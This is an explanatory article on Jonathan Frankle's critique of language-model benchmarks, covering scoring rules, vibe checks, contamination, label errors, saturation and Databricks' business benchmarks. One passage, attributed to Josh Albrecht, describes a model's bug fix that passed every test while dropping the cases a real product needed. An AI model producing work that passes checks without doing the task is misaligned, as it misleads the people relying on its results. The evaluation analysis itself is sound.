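# Jonathan Frankle on evaluating language models and the limits of benchmarks

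## What benchmark scores measure and what Frankle says they miss

Jonathan Frankle is a computer scientist and the chief AI scientist of Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing business data. He became known as a doctoral student at MIT for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the same task by itself. According to the Berkman Klein Center, that work won a best-paper award at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2019. He was then on the founding team of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train their own language models, and moved to Databricks when it bought the start-up in 2023. Databricks' *Jonathan Frankle*, a speaker biography, gives the price as $1.3 billion.

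Since 2023, Frankle has argued that the usual public tests of language models miss much of what people want from the models, and that a company should find a way to measure what it wants before paying to train one. Judging that argument requires knowing how the tests turn text into scores.

### How an answer becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmarks to compare models. Many consist of multiple-choice questions. MMLU, for years one of the best known, has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

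A language model has no boxes to tick. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by choosing one token after another. An evaluator can therefore score a multiple-choice question without letting the model write anything. Suppose the question is which planet lies closest to the sun, with Venus as A, Mercury as B, Mars as C and Earth as D, and suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:". The probabilities for the next token might look like this (the numbers are invented):

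| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.08 |
| B | 0.21 |
| C | 0.03 |
| D | 0.05 |
| All other tokens together | 0.63 |

The evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters, picks B because its 0.21 is the highest, and marks the model right. But if the token "The" has a probability of 0.30, a person who typed the same prompt would probably have seen a sentence starting with "The", which could have named any planet. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, gives a similar example. The model earned a point for ranking the right letter above the other three, although its most probable next word was "Zygote".

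A model's MMLU score also depends on the scoring rule. Hugging Face ran three versions of MMLU on the same models. The original version compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, gave a point only if the model's output was the right letter, and a third version, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text. Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7% under HELM's rule and 48.8% under EleutherAI's. Falcon-40B got 57.1% and 52.7%, so the two models' ranking reversed even though the questions were the same. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM has models write out the letter as text because many companies no longer let outsiders see token probabilities.

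Dohmann's *Blazingly Fast LLM Evaluation for In-Context Learning* describes another variant, which MosaicML used. Its software ran the question with each possible answer through the model and calculated the answer's perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The answer with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's choice. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, so it would be chosen over one with probabilities 0.2 and 0.2, which has a perplexity of 5.

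None of this works for a summary or a translation, where the evaluator has no list of options. Evaluators have traditionally measured word overlap instead. A person writes a reference text, and a program counts the words and short word sequences that the model's text shares with it. BLEU, from machine translation, is based on the share of the model's wording that also occurs in the reference, with a penalty for very short output. ROUGE, from summarisation, usually measures the share of the reference that the model reproduced. Suppose the reference is "The company lost money because fuel prices rose." The sentence "The company made money because fuel prices rose" contains seven of its eight words but reverses its meaning, while "Higher fuel costs pushed the firm into the red" keeps the meaning but contains only two of the eight.

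Code is easier to evaluate because a program can run it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. A solution counts if it passes the tests. People wrote the problems by hand, partly because solutions to existing ones were already in the models' training data. Nobody reads the models' solutions, and Frankle has complained that the name misleads people into thinking that someone does. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a solution would work in a real product. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the AI company Imbue, described a published example from a later, harder coding benchmark. A model's bug fix passed every test by forcing text into a basic character set, but it dropped the cases that a real product would have needed to handle.

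### What MosaicML could not measure in 2023

Frankle's case against these scores comes from work on MPT-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that MosaicML released in May 2023. Training it cost roughly $200,000. The company compared it with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model of the same size, on twelve tasks, and Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that each model came first on six. Nine of the tasks were multiple choice, and the other three called for a missing word or a short factual answer.

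Frankle had taken charge of the training data, and in an interview that month, Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, he explained why scores of this kind had been a poor guide. He said that people ask a model for open-ended generation, such as a summary or a plan, and that hardly anyone sends it multiple-choice questions. In another talk that year, which UX Magazine summarised, he showed an item from HellaSwag, one of the twelve tasks, about a woman with a bucket and a dog trying to avoid a bath. He thought it was a legitimate research question but very unlike anything a person would type into ChatGPT.

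There were tests of open-ended generation too, but they relied on BLEU or ROUGE, and Frankle considered both very bad ways to compare texts, because a paper has many great summaries and a reference is only one of them. That left human judges. He called them the gold standard, to some extent, and said that MosaicML could not afford to have people look at a model every ten minutes while it trained. (AI judges, models that score other models' output, have since taken over some of that work.)

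So MosaicML chose its training data using measures that Frankle did not trust. The team tried several mixes of web pages, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. One old web collection, C4, kept scoring very well, and nobody could say why. Its makers had cleaned it crudely, for instance by throwing out everything that contained a curly bracket. MosaicML had removed any overlap between C4 and the test questions, so memorised answers could not explain the result. A newer collection, supposedly cleaned in the same way, did much worse. The scores could not show whether C4 was better data or just closer in style to the tests. Frankle settled on two rules of thumb. The mix had to score at least as well as the newer collection's English portion, and beyond that he favoured variety, since customers would use the model for many different purposes. "You're only as good as your evaluation," he said,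 and past a certain point he could only shrug and make reasonable choices.

The same weakness affects the project's more exact-sounding findings. MosaicML made code 10% of the training text, after finding in experiments that the share could rise to 20% without harming the model's performance on natural language. The company measured that performance with its own evaluation, so it would have missed any decline in the quality of long answers that the evaluation didn't detect.

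This is one developer's account of one model. Frankle described a mismatch between how models are tested and how they are used, but gave no data showing that models with higher scores disappointed their users.

### Vibe checks

The team kept a set of prompts and looked at how the model's answers changed during training. One prompt asked for games that a three-year-old and a seven-year-old would both enjoy. Frankle told Latent Space that watching that answer develop was worth a lot more to him than the metrics. When the model came out, he conceded in a Twitter thread that quantitative tests do not capture the real-world quality of generated text, and he invited readers to play with the models and decide for themselves (Frankle, 2023).

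The games prompt tests something that no multiple-choice item does, because it has many good answers and each must suit two ages at once. But a vibe check is a weak basis for any general claim. It covers only a handful of prompts, and the reader knows which version of the model is newer and probably hopes it is better. The same model can also give a good answer on one run and a dull one on the next, so a change between two readings may be luck. And since nobody has written down what counts as a good answer, a second reader cannot check the first reader's verdict.

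In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people, about this kind of informal testing. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. That fits Frankle's complaint, although people who answer such a survey on social media may well already distrust benchmarks. The paper's experiments fit his view less well. The researchers rewrote coding problems to suit invented users and had AI models judge the answers from each user's point of view. In one comparison of two OpenAI models, one model's win rate for a "beginner" was 3% on the original problems, 6% when the rewording had nothing to do with the user, and 77% on the personalised problems. If real users differ as much as the invented ones, a vibe check mostly shows which model suits the person who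 did it.

A model's charm can also skew vibe checks. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who thinks a developer can easily game them by giving a model a better personality. Ruthenis had been fooled himself by a Deep Research tool, whose summaries first struck him as dense and intelligent, and later as mostly filler.

### Can a bad test still rank models?

A test that is nothing like real use can still rank models correctly. A developer choosing between two data mixes needs only the ranking, so a HellaSwag score is enough if general ability drives both test scores and real usefulness. This is the best reply to Frankle, and he accepts much of it. In June 2024, in Latent Space's *State of the Art*, he said that none of the existing evaluations were good but that they had given the field "useful hills to climb". The researchers he saw succeed were the ones who could work with flawed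 evaluations.

His colleagues at Databricks had by then tried to find out which benchmarks were the least flawed. *Calibrating the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet* (Barton, 2024) describes their tests of the company's Evaluation Gauntlet, a set of 39 public benchmarks in six areas: language understanding, reading comprehension, symbolic problem solving, world knowledge, commonsense and programming. The team trained five models with 3 billion parameters each on increasing amounts of text, from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, so the last model took 25 times as much computation as the first. Earlier research had established that models of this kind get better with more training. The team trusted that finding more than any single benchmark, so they checked which benchmarks ranked the five models in order of how much training they had received.

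Databricks sorted the benchmarks into four groups. The first ranked the models correctly however many worked examples the prompt contained, and the second did so only with a particular number. Scores on Strategy QA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, rose with training when the prompt had no examples but fell when it had one, so the team set a default number for each benchmark in the second group. Scores in the third group did not improve steadily or even got worse. The team suspected lopsided answer keys, near-identical questions and experts who disagreed about the right answer, and dropped these benchmarks. On the fourth group, which included MMLU, models of this size did no better than guessing. The team kept these benchmarks, with a warning, because they covered mathematics and other subjects in which it wanted its models to improve.

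The method is sensible, but five models is a small sample. A benchmark that produced pure noise would still put five models in the right order once in 120 attempts, and each additional number of examples tried is another attempt. The bigger problem is that a score could rise with computation because models become more useful or because they get better at the test's format. A benchmark for a quality that people value but extra training does not reliably improve, such as admitting uncertainty, would also look faulty, and the team would discard it. Databricks acknowledged that some benchmarks may measure abilities that do not always grow with scale, in which case its decisions would have been misguided. The calibration gave researchers a steadier signal for comparing training experiments, which Frankle had lacked in 2023, but it did not show whether that signal reflected anything a customer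 would notice.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) compares a benchmark's ranking of models with real-world results for one task, predicting what happens when a company changes something. Across 12 models, the ranking on the benchmark and the ranking on real changes had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This result is fragile, because the correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. The benchmark ranked the better forecaster higher in 89% of model pairs. LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the answer they prefer, did so in 60% of the pairs it covered. That is little better than chance, and a poor result for vibe checks on a mass scale. The benchmark's results support the reply to Frankle for a test built around the task in question, but they offer no support for HellaSwag.

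Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A knowledge test and a reasoning test often ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. The choice of test therefore hardly seems to matter for finding out which models are generally stronger, but a reasoning test reveals little about reasoning in particular. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. The study left out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so it found this agreement only among the kind of test that Frankle objects to.

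Rankings are also least reliable between models of similar strength, which is where buyers need them most. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that combining more benchmarks makes it easier to predict how closely ranked models will be ordered on a benchmark that was left out, but the order remains hard to establish near the top of the scale. When the researchers split saved answers from a mathematics benchmark in half, 24 of 32 model orderings from the first half held in the second, and the other eight were reversed.

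### Needles and puzzles

In the June 2024 conversation, where Albrecht was the other guest, Frankle also gave his opinion of two tests popular at the time. One was the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester plants a sentence, such as a secret passphrase, somewhere in a very long text and asks the model to find it.

Frankle said this odd test exists because writing ordinary questions about a thousand-page book, and checking the answers, requires someone to read the book, which costs more than most developers will pay. A test for long texts therefore has to be correct by construction, meaning that the tester knows the answer before creating the example, and planting a sentence is the simplest way to do that. But he knew of nobody who hides passphrases in books and needs a model to find them, and the test checks only whether a model can locate one spot, not whether it can use the whole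 text. As evidence, he noted that a model will still find the planted sentence when engineers store its working memory of the text at drastically reduced precision. A high score means little, though a low score is informative because a model that cannot find one sentence is unlikely to manage a summary.

He preferred to fill the long prompt with solved examples. For instance, a tester might take thousands of customer emails that staff have already sorted by topic, put ten of them in the prompt with their labels, then a hundred, then a thousand, and have the model sort new emails each time. If the model uses everything in the prompt, its accuracy should climb. The tester can also train the model on the same examples, called fine-tuning, to get a strong baseline for what can be learned from the data. As with the needle test, the answers are known in advance. But the method needs tasks with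 a recorded right answer, so testers can't use it to judge whether a model wrote a good summary of a long report, which was the sort of request Frankle started from in 2023.

The other test was ARC-AGI, created by the researcher François Chollet and unrelated to the ARC science questions in the MPT-7B comparison. It consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Frankle objected that he could not think of one among Databricks' roughly 12,000 customers who wanted AI to solve abstract reasoning problems. They wanted things like a model that could hold a conversation about their data while it ran database queries in the background. He was not trying to build general intelligence, and he doubted that he would care about the kind of intelligence ARC-AGI measured even if he were.

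The interviewer, Shawn Wang, known as Swyx, pointed out that schools had used this kind of puzzle to sort him as a child. People have long used abstract tests as a proxy for general ability, and a proxy does not have to resemble what it predicts. Albrecht took a position between the two. He shared the worry that a developer can spend a lot of time getting good at such puzzles, or at programming contests, without making a model more useful for daily work. But he saw a place for the puzzles as toys in the scientific sense, tools for learning something about a model, so long as nobody makes the score a goal. The puzzles have no business content, so a model cannot fail them because it doesn't know accounting or law, and researchers can study how it searches for a rule.

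Frankle did not really answer this, and he hardly needed to for his purposes. A company that wants reliable database queries is choosing among models that may all be good at puzzles, and it needs to know which one writes correct queries for its own tables.

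## Leaked, mislabelled and saturated tests

A benchmark can test the right task and still give misleading scores. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises a score without any gain in skill. Label errors, questions whose recorded answer is wrong or whose wording allows several answers, lower the scores of models that answered sensibly. A benchmark is saturated when the good models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, which can happen even when every score is accurate. People often confuse these faults, although each needs a different remedy.

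Frankle has said little directly about contamination. He has said more about label errors and saturation, mostly in the June 2024 conversation with Albrecht.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them, with their answers, were in a model's training data. The model gets all 100 right and answers the other 900 at its true accuracy of 70%, so it gets 730 right and scores 73%. In general, if a share c of the questions has leaked and the model's true accuracy is s, the leak adds c × (1 − s) to the score, here 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would gain only half a point, because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

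The effect on rankings depends on which models saw the leaked questions. If every model saw the same ones, the order stays the same and the gaps shrink by a tenth. The order can change if only one model saw them, because a model that would otherwise score 70% can overtake a clean model at 72%.

A model can train on a benchmark's questions and still get many of them wrong. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, well above the 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples, but it still failed nearly half the time on questions it had trained on. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher than both, at 61.2%.

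### How questions leak

Test questions can leak into training data without anyone cheating, because developers gather training text from the web, which is full of benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists sources that are harder to spot, such as blog posts and teaching materials that walk through the solutions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that people also copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets. A developer who blocks the original may therefore still pick up a copy. Questions can also leak through synthetic data, when a contaminated model reproduces them in text that developers use to train the next model.

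Even running a test can leak it, because an evaluator who tests a model through a company's API has to send that company the questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that the company may store the questions and train on them later.

### Looking for leaks

The usual check for leaked questions is to search the training data for long word sequences that also occur in the test. Outsiders can rarely do this, because few developers publish their training data, and the search misses paraphrases. Frankle's one specific remark on the subject was that memorisation could not explain the C4 web collection's good scores. He did not tell Latent Space how MosaicML had removed the overlap with its test questions. If MosaicML used ordinary text matching, it ruled out copied questions but not reworded ones, and his conclusion was a little too strong.

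Another approach is to write new questions in the style of the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models' scores dropped by up to 8%, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The new questions must be exactly as hard as the old ones for this check to work, which is difficult to arrange.

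Changing the existing questions takes less work. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a logic test, turning "animal" into "angel", for example. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on the new version in all four prompting set-ups, while the much smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two newer models as coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the familiar tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Such drops may mean that the tasks leaked, that the developers tuned the models to tasks of this kind, or that the altered versions are harder.

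An evaluator can check whether a model has memorised a multiple-choice test by shuffling the options. Swyx, the host of the June 2024 conversation, mentioned this check and thought that a big drop in the score would show memorisation. But Albrecht had just described how a weak model may favour the letter A whatever the question, and shuffling would change that model's score even if the test had not leaked. A model that has memorised the text of the right answer, and not just its letter, would pass the check.

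The most direct evidence of leakage comes from letting a model keep writing after it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models this way, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Some wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers, though the prompt contained none of that text. One output reproduced a typo from HumanEval, "examble". Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems and 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%. Only complete, word-for-word matches counted, so a match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training. A low count is weaker evidence that a test did not leak, since a model can benefit from a question that it cannot recite.

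### How much leaks matter

The same researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. DeepSeek's average over 20 benchmarks fell by only 1.5 points, but ERNIE's fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four.

This penalty makes the score underestimate the model's skill. In the example of the 1,000 questions, it would lower the reported 73% to 63%, although the true figure is 70%. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the questions without a detected leak, against 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the leak raised its score by roughly five points. On HumanEval, only six problems were left, too few for such an estimate.

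Other studies disagree about how often leaks change a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that they rarely do. The paper also explains why the question is hard to settle by comparing models trained before and after a benchmark came out. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, all 12 models in one dataset were too recent to serve as a clean comparison. Adding older models did not help much, because they were also far weaker.

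A model may score well on a forecasting question because the outcome was in its training data. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the gap between large cloud models and models run on a local computer shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when the researchers kept only events after the models' training cutoffs.

The evidence is weaker in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a competition exam, with their scores on an older maths test. Models released after the exam did slightly better on it than their older scores would predict. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but it is also consistent with a modest leak.

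Leaks are common, but their effect ranges from almost nothing to most of a model's lead, so a buyer can't correct for them by lowering every score by the same amount.

### Useful hills and bad answer keys

Frankle defended flawed benchmarks as useful hills to climb, rejecting two extremes. He told Latent Space that some people ignore benchmarks and look only at the loss, the error that training reduces, while others believe benchmarks matter a lot but find them all broken and don't know what to do. He thought the important question was whether researchers were climbing the right hills.

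His evidence for progress was, by his own account, an anecdotal impression that models got better from year to year. The defence also applies to the field as a whole, so it is little help to a buyer choosing between two closely ranked models.

Label errors can hide the highest score a model can legitimately reach on a benchmark. Frankle's example was MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, four of which, by his count, have the wrong label. A model that reads every digit correctly therefore scores 99.96%, and it can reach 100% only by giving the wrong answer on those four. A perfect score is a sign that something is wrong with the model, perhaps that it has memorised the test.

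Albrecht's company, Imbue, had looked for such errors in 11 public benchmarks, among them HellaSwag, GSM8K and the reading test RACE. Imbue's *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes the method. Ten people answered each of 1,000 suspect questions, rated their confidence and marked how far 13 possible problems applied, such as a missing correct option. On the worst question from one science benchmark, they split evenly between the answers "keep your brain clean" and "should be ate when they are green". Imbue collected 450,000 judgements in all, including those on further questions from two of the benchmarks. It used the judgements on the suspect questions to train a model that predicts a question's quality, and removed the worst 4.2% of the public questions. It also checked questions on which most of the tested models had been marked wrong, and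 found 179 with an incorrect recorded answer.

On several of the benchmarks, all six models Imbue tested got nearly every unambiguous question right. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected how well each one guessed what the writer of a bad question meant. This work excited Frankle because it showed that developers often have less room to improve on a benchmark than they think.

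Imbue's method probably overstates the point somewhat. Its quality score is higher for questions that people answered confidently and in agreement, so it favours easy questions as well as clear ones. Its predictor correctly sorted only 61% of unseen questions into the good or bad half. Imbue also checked only the questions that most models missed, so its corrections were bound to mostly raise scores, and wrong labels that the models happened to match stayed in.

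Imbue also paid people to write a new version of each benchmark, which could not have leaked. The models compared much as before, so leaks probably did not determine the original rankings. The exceptions show how hard it is to write equivalent questions. The new HellaSwag used passages from across the web, while the original relied heavily on WikiHow, and models that Imbue had fine-tuned on the original did worse on the new version. The new GSM8K was harder than the original. Imbue then published the new questions, so they could now leak too.

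### When the scores bunch together

A common rule of thumb is that a benchmark stops separating the best models once many of them score above 90%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, which was the leading general test through 2023 but stopped being useful for ranking top models once they all passed 90%. The real ceiling may be lower than 100%, though. If 6% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 94%, and a higher score is suspicious.

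Contamination makes benchmarks saturate sooner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the remaining information in an old and widely copied benchmark is in the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. Averaging scores over all the questions obscures that information.

Saturation also depends on the models being compared. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates that the best models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94% on a set of hard competition maths problems, up from 3% in its earliest data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, they reach only about 52%. A company choosing among small models could therefore still learn something from MMLU-Pro, but very little from the maths problems.

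### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, had all three faults. A model has to fix each bug, and its fix must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each task, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

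Because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One accepted a fix only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

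The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated before. (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".) If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best score of 80.9% was already close to that.

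GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, a result comparable to a perfect score on MNIST. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced some original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini recited details of a fix from the task's ID number alone. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores.

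OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described a second audit, which found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The 80.3% score is hard to reconcile with the audit. If the broken tasks rejected every solution based only on the stated requirements, a model working from those requirements alone could not score above 70%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which explains part of the difference. For the rest, the models must have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, or the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken.

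SWE-bench Verified partly supports Frankle's defence. OpenAI says it gave a strong signal of progress early on. The benchmark was a useful target for roughly a year and a half, but its flaws mattered more as the models' scores neared the maximum.

### Public and private questions

One response to leaks is to keep the questions secret. A developer can't train on questions it has never received, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, are public. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Mathematicians might have caught many of the errors earlier if they could have read the whole set.

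Even when a test is private, an AI company may have the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has access to the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch conceded that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known the details of this arrangement.

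In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise based on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The organisers would hide the questions and answers but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. This would help outsiders judge whether a benchmark is relevant, which is Frankle's main concern. It would help less with label errors, because outsiders couldn't check the hidden answers. Independent reviewers with confidential access could look for errors, but a few more people would then be in a position to leak the questions.

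Replacing the questions regularly requires less secrecy, but it takes constant work and makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose instead to publish each question only as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it. A model could produce an answer from those numbers, but developers could not easily train on them. People could not read the questions in that form, so checking them would still be a problem. Companies that offer their models only through an API would also have to cooperate.

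A company that tests models for its own use can keep its questions private and still have its own experts check every answer, but it must send the questions to an outside provider whenever it tests someone else's model through an API.

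## Benchmarks built from business tasks

A company has reason to write its own test only if public rankings could lead it to the wrong model, and Frankle thinks they could. In a 2025 interview on *AI+Data in the Enterprise*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Madrona, he described general intelligence as the idea that one system will handle almost every problem with little customisation. Databricks prefers what it calls data intelligence, the idea that each company has its own data, processes and view of the world, and that its AI should fit them. Frankle admitted that the contrast was "very polemic" and that the answer would lie somewhere in between. The contrast also suits Databricks, which sells the tools for that kind of customisation.

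If Frankle is right, the model that leads the general benchmarks will often not be the best one for a particular company's work. This prediction can be tested, and it would be wrong if the same few models led everywhere.

### The Domain Intelligence Benchmark Suite

Frankle co-authored one attempt to check, with Koppol, Yuen and others. *Benchmarking Domain Intelligence* compared 14 models on the Domain Intelligence Benchmark Suite (DIBS). The models include OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which places the work around the end of 2024. The suite covers three tasks that Databricks' customers often want done, and the team compared results on two of them with results on academic tests of the same tasks.

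| Job | Business tests | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Turning text into structured data | Text2JSON | None |
| Choosing the right software function to call | BFCL with every function on offer; BFCL with ten functions on offer | BFCL; Nexus |
| Finding documents and answering from them | DocsQA; FinanceBench; ManufactQA | Natural Questions |

BFCL, a function-calling test from Berkeley, normally offers the model four functions. Companies may have hundreds or thousands, so the team wrote two harder versions. The model chose from all the functions in the benchmark in one version and from ten picked by a search tool in the other. Among the document tests, DocsQA contains real users' questions about Databricks' software, FinanceBench covers company filings, and ManufactQA contains simulated customer requests for technical help from a semiconductor manufacturer.

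Most models scored between 85% and 90% on Natural Questions, which is based on Wikipedia. Their scores were lower and more spread out on the business documents, and even the best model got only about 62% on Text2JSON. Some of the rankings were surprising. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, beat every other model at choosing from ten functions. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the larger o1-preview on two of the three business document tests, but did notably worse on FinanceBench.

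Koppol and colleagues reported no correlation between models' rankings on academic and business tests, and concluded that academic rankings do not necessarily carry over to business tasks. Their evidence is fairly weak. Most models scored within five points of each other on Natural Questions, too close for a reliable ranking. Two of the strongest general models of the time also did well on the six business tests, with o1-preview among the top scorers on five and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four. Some of those tests did not closely resemble business tasks, since Text2JSON used Wikipedia-style passages and the function tests were adapted from an academic benchmark.

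The results better support the more modest claim that a buyer who looked only at Natural Questions would have wrongly concluded that most of the models were nearly interchangeable and had little room left to improve.

### OfficeQA

In late 2025 Databricks released OfficeQA, a benchmark for a single task, grounded reasoning, which means answering questions from a given collection of documents and tables. *Introducing OfficeQA* presents 246 questions about some 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. Frankle is not among its authors, or those of its two successors, but their complaints about other benchmarks resemble his. They objected that ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the puzzle test he had dismissed, is too abstract, and that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, requires PhD-level expertise. OfficeQA's questions need only school mathematics, but people took about 50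 minutes to answer each one, mostly to find the right numbers.

The Treasury has published the Bulletins since 1939. Each has 100 to 200 pages of text, charts and complicated tables on federal finances. The issues before 1996 are scans of paper. Issues often revise figures from earlier ones. Databricks chose the Bulletins because they resemble a company's archive but are free to publish.

Databricks wrote the first questions for *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), and two data-annotation companies wrote more. A second person answered each question from the same pages, and a third reviewed any disagreement. The team then ran AI agents on the questions and had people review the conflicting answers. The team reworded a question if an agent's answer was as valid as the recorded one, and corrected the recorded answer if the agent's was better. Imbue, by contrast, had to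 look for such errors in benchmarks that were already public.

The team also removed questions that models could answer without the documents, and there were more of these than one might expect. One question required a statistical comparison of average Treasury bond rates in 1942–1945 and 1946–1949, and a model calculated the right result from rates it had memorized.

Scoring is automatic because 99% of the answers to the harder questions are numbers. If the recorded answer is y and the model's answer is ŷ, the relative error is |ŷ − y| / y × 100%. The main score allows no error, so an answer of 543.1 million is wrong if the recorded answer is 543 million. That error is 0.02%, which would pass with a tolerance of 0.1%. Automatic scoring requires no human or AI judges, but it excludes the summaries and plans that Frankle had complained nobody could measure.

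### From a scanned page to an answer

One question asks for the inflation-adjusted difference in US national defence spending between 1940 and 1953. It specifies that the agent must add up the figures for individual calendar months.

The first step is parsing, or turning the scanned tables into text. Software may read 508 as 608, or shift a column, putting numbers under the wrong heading. The second step is retrieval, in which the agent has to find the monthly figures in two bulletins. A ready-made annual total may be for the fiscal year, which covers different months. Agents also tend to stop at the first plausible number, even when a later bulletin has revised it. Finally, the agent adds the twelve months of each year, looks up the consumer price index on the web, adjusts for inflation, subtracts and rounds to two decimal places.

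With exact scoring, a single misread digit in any of the 24 monthly figures makes the answer wrong. If the software reads each figure correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all 24 correctly about 79% of the time (0.99²⁴), before counting any mistakes by the agent.

### Scores on the Treasury Bulletins

At launch, models without the documents answered about 2% of the questions correctly. VentureBeat reported that with the PDFs, an agent running GPT-5.1 got 43.5% and one running Claude Opus 4.5 got 37.4%. When Databricks instead gave the agents text extracted from the pages by its own parsing product, `ai_parse_document`, GPT-5.1's score rose to 52.8% and Claude's to 67.8%. Even when the team handed the models exactly the pages they needed, parsing raised GPT-5.1's score by 32 points, to about 70%.

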